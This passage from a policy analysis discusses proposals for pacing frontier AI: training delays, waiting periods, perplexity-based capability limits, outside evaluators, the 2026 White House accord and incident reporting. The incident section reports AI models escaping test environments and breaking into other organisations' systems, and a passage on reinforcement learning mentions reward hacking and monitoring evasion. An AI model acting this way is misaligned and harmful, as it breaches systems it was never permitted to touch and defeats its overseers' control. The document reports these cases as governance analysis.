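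Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the effect on dangerous AI is much smaller than six weeks. Lifland also estimated the effect of a "waiting period", another measure Amodei proposed, which requires a company that has built a better model to wait before using it to develop later ones. Anthropic will experiment with 14 days, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90.

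| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that outdoes top experts at nearly all desk work |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | The same estimate covers both |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

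These are medians from very wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. The first two rows differ because the two measures affect research differently. While Anthropic delays one large run, its researchers can keep improving methods with existing models, so most of the six weeks is not lost. A waiting period slows the process that speeds up AI research, and does so again with every new model. A treaty clause on waiting periods might therefore achieve more than one on training dates, although inspectors would have to check how a company uses its own models internally.

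Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises a more basic doubt, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can see when training really starts. It accepts that the company postponed something, since the delay also appeared in Anthropic's October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough and which research counts as safety work, and is therefore exempt, during the 14 days. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so the rise doesn't prove the delay cost nothing, but investors evidently did not see it as a serious loss.

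The deeper disagreement is about whether companies in one country can slow down enough. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and he expects good choices to make the risks very small. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary. Since the American lead over China is at most about a year, he concludes that only an international agreement could allow a slowdown that long. If negotiations failed after the pause he recommends, he would resume research only slowly.

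Domestic measures may still be a sensible way to begin. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. If that is right, the United States would lose less of its lead than it might seem. How much less depends on how far China relies on copying, which even American officials dispute.

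### Limits on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI has offered a different approach, in which companies agree on common limits to how capable AI may become and raise them as safeguards improve. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In November, Pachocki proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before the company trains it to do anything useful. Lower perplexity, or equivalently lower pretraining loss, means better predictions. OpenAI published its own figures to start the process, although they show competitors where it stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed this and thought perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

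Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would account for improvements from better methods as well as from more chips. This difference already matters because, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply to OpenAI's "AI speed limit" proposal, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. President Biden's old reporting threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed most of these models, as would the ceiling of 10²⁷ in *A Narrow Path*.

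Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in return and explained why he would not base a limit on loss alone. After pretraining, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. This can make it much more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan illustrated the problem by comparing figures for OpenAI's older models with scores on a general index of capability.

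| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also argues that companies could manipulate the measure once something depended on it. For example, a developer might choose training data that made its model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text but better at the skills the limit was meant to control. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want.

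These are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, but Anthropic also has an interest here, since any limit binds a leading company first. Kaplan's alternative combines tests of finished models, checks on whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, outside evaluators and waiting periods. This would be harder to game than a single number, but also much harder to write into a treaty, because diplomats would have to agree on five measures, each with its own tests, and on what to do when they conflicted.

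The safety institutes could help with the narrower version of the proposal. Two companies can compare their loss figures only if they measure them on the same text, but a company that has seen the text can train on it. One institute, or several together, could keep a secret set of texts and run the measurement as a neutral party. The network already does this kind of work.

### Evaluators with a desk inside

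Amodei's first step has progressed furthest. In September Anthropic promised "employee-like access" for outside evaluators, and Sam Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in people from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and check published figures on how much research AI does by itself, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI will let outside groups assess models during training as well as before release. But its 22 September announcement named no partner and set no terms of access, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*.

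The best evidence of how this works in practice is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. METR's researchers saw internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which findings depended on them.

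Mowshowitz complains that this is less than the access the companies promised, and readers have to take METR's word for much of it. But it is also a small working example of a third party that sees the secrets and reports only its conclusions, which Coe and Vaynman thought could ease the conflict between checking and secrecy. If METR can do this between Anthropic and the public, a body that both Washington and Beijing trusted might do it between governments, though finding one would be much harder. Anthropic invited METR, chose what to show it and could end the arrangement, and no government would accept those terms from a rival.

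### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Companies will monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check them independently. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

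The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* presents the accord as confirmation that the United States will keep to self-regulation. However, the signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

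An earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023, suggests what to expect. They included outside testing and better protection of model weights. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues later scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, where secrecy can be useful. But outsiders can't tell which companies are quietly keeping their promises, which is a serious weakness in any commitment meant to reassure a rival government.

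The 2026 accord could do better than the earlier commitments, which mostly relied on the companies' own accounts, because it provides for outside audits. But the published text does not name the auditors or specify who appoints them, and a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Lee and Hedlin suggest that a public agency or industry body should choose and pay the auditors, which would fix this. With that change, the accord would provide most of what the conditional treaty requires of accredited private firms, at least for American developers.

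### Incident reports that stop at the boardroom

The accord's controls on hacking followed a series of disclosures. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI have reported incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Each company decided what to publish and when, whereas under the accord the reports go to the accord's board.

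California's law goes further by requiring large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers those that kill or injure someone, or that show a greater risk of catastrophe, so OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal would probably fall outside it. The reports also go to California, which has no duty to warn Australia.

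International reporting of AI incidents could start small, as nuclear accident reporting did with the IAEA's voluntary guidelines. The network of safety institutes could agree on a common form that records what happened, when and to whom, and on a contact in each government to receive it. Members would not need new legal powers, but companies could choose whether to fill in the form until national laws required it. If a serious accident followed, negotiators would have a form that officials had already used.

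### Where China takes part

China is not a member of the institutes' network. It has set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links several research institutes but lacks UK AISI's testing mandate. Among Chinese companies, Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, but none of the three was among the twelve companies with a published framework in Stelling's review. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate set of safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. These cover testing and security much as the Seoul commitments do, but no American company has signed them.

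The pacing proposals have divided the United States and China more than they have brought them together. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. That accusation does not fit the third step of Amodei's plan, which foresees coordination with authoritarian governments, but it has some basis in the rest. Amodei also wants tighter restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger measures against copying American models. China would therefore be joining a plan whose earlier steps were meant to keep it behind.
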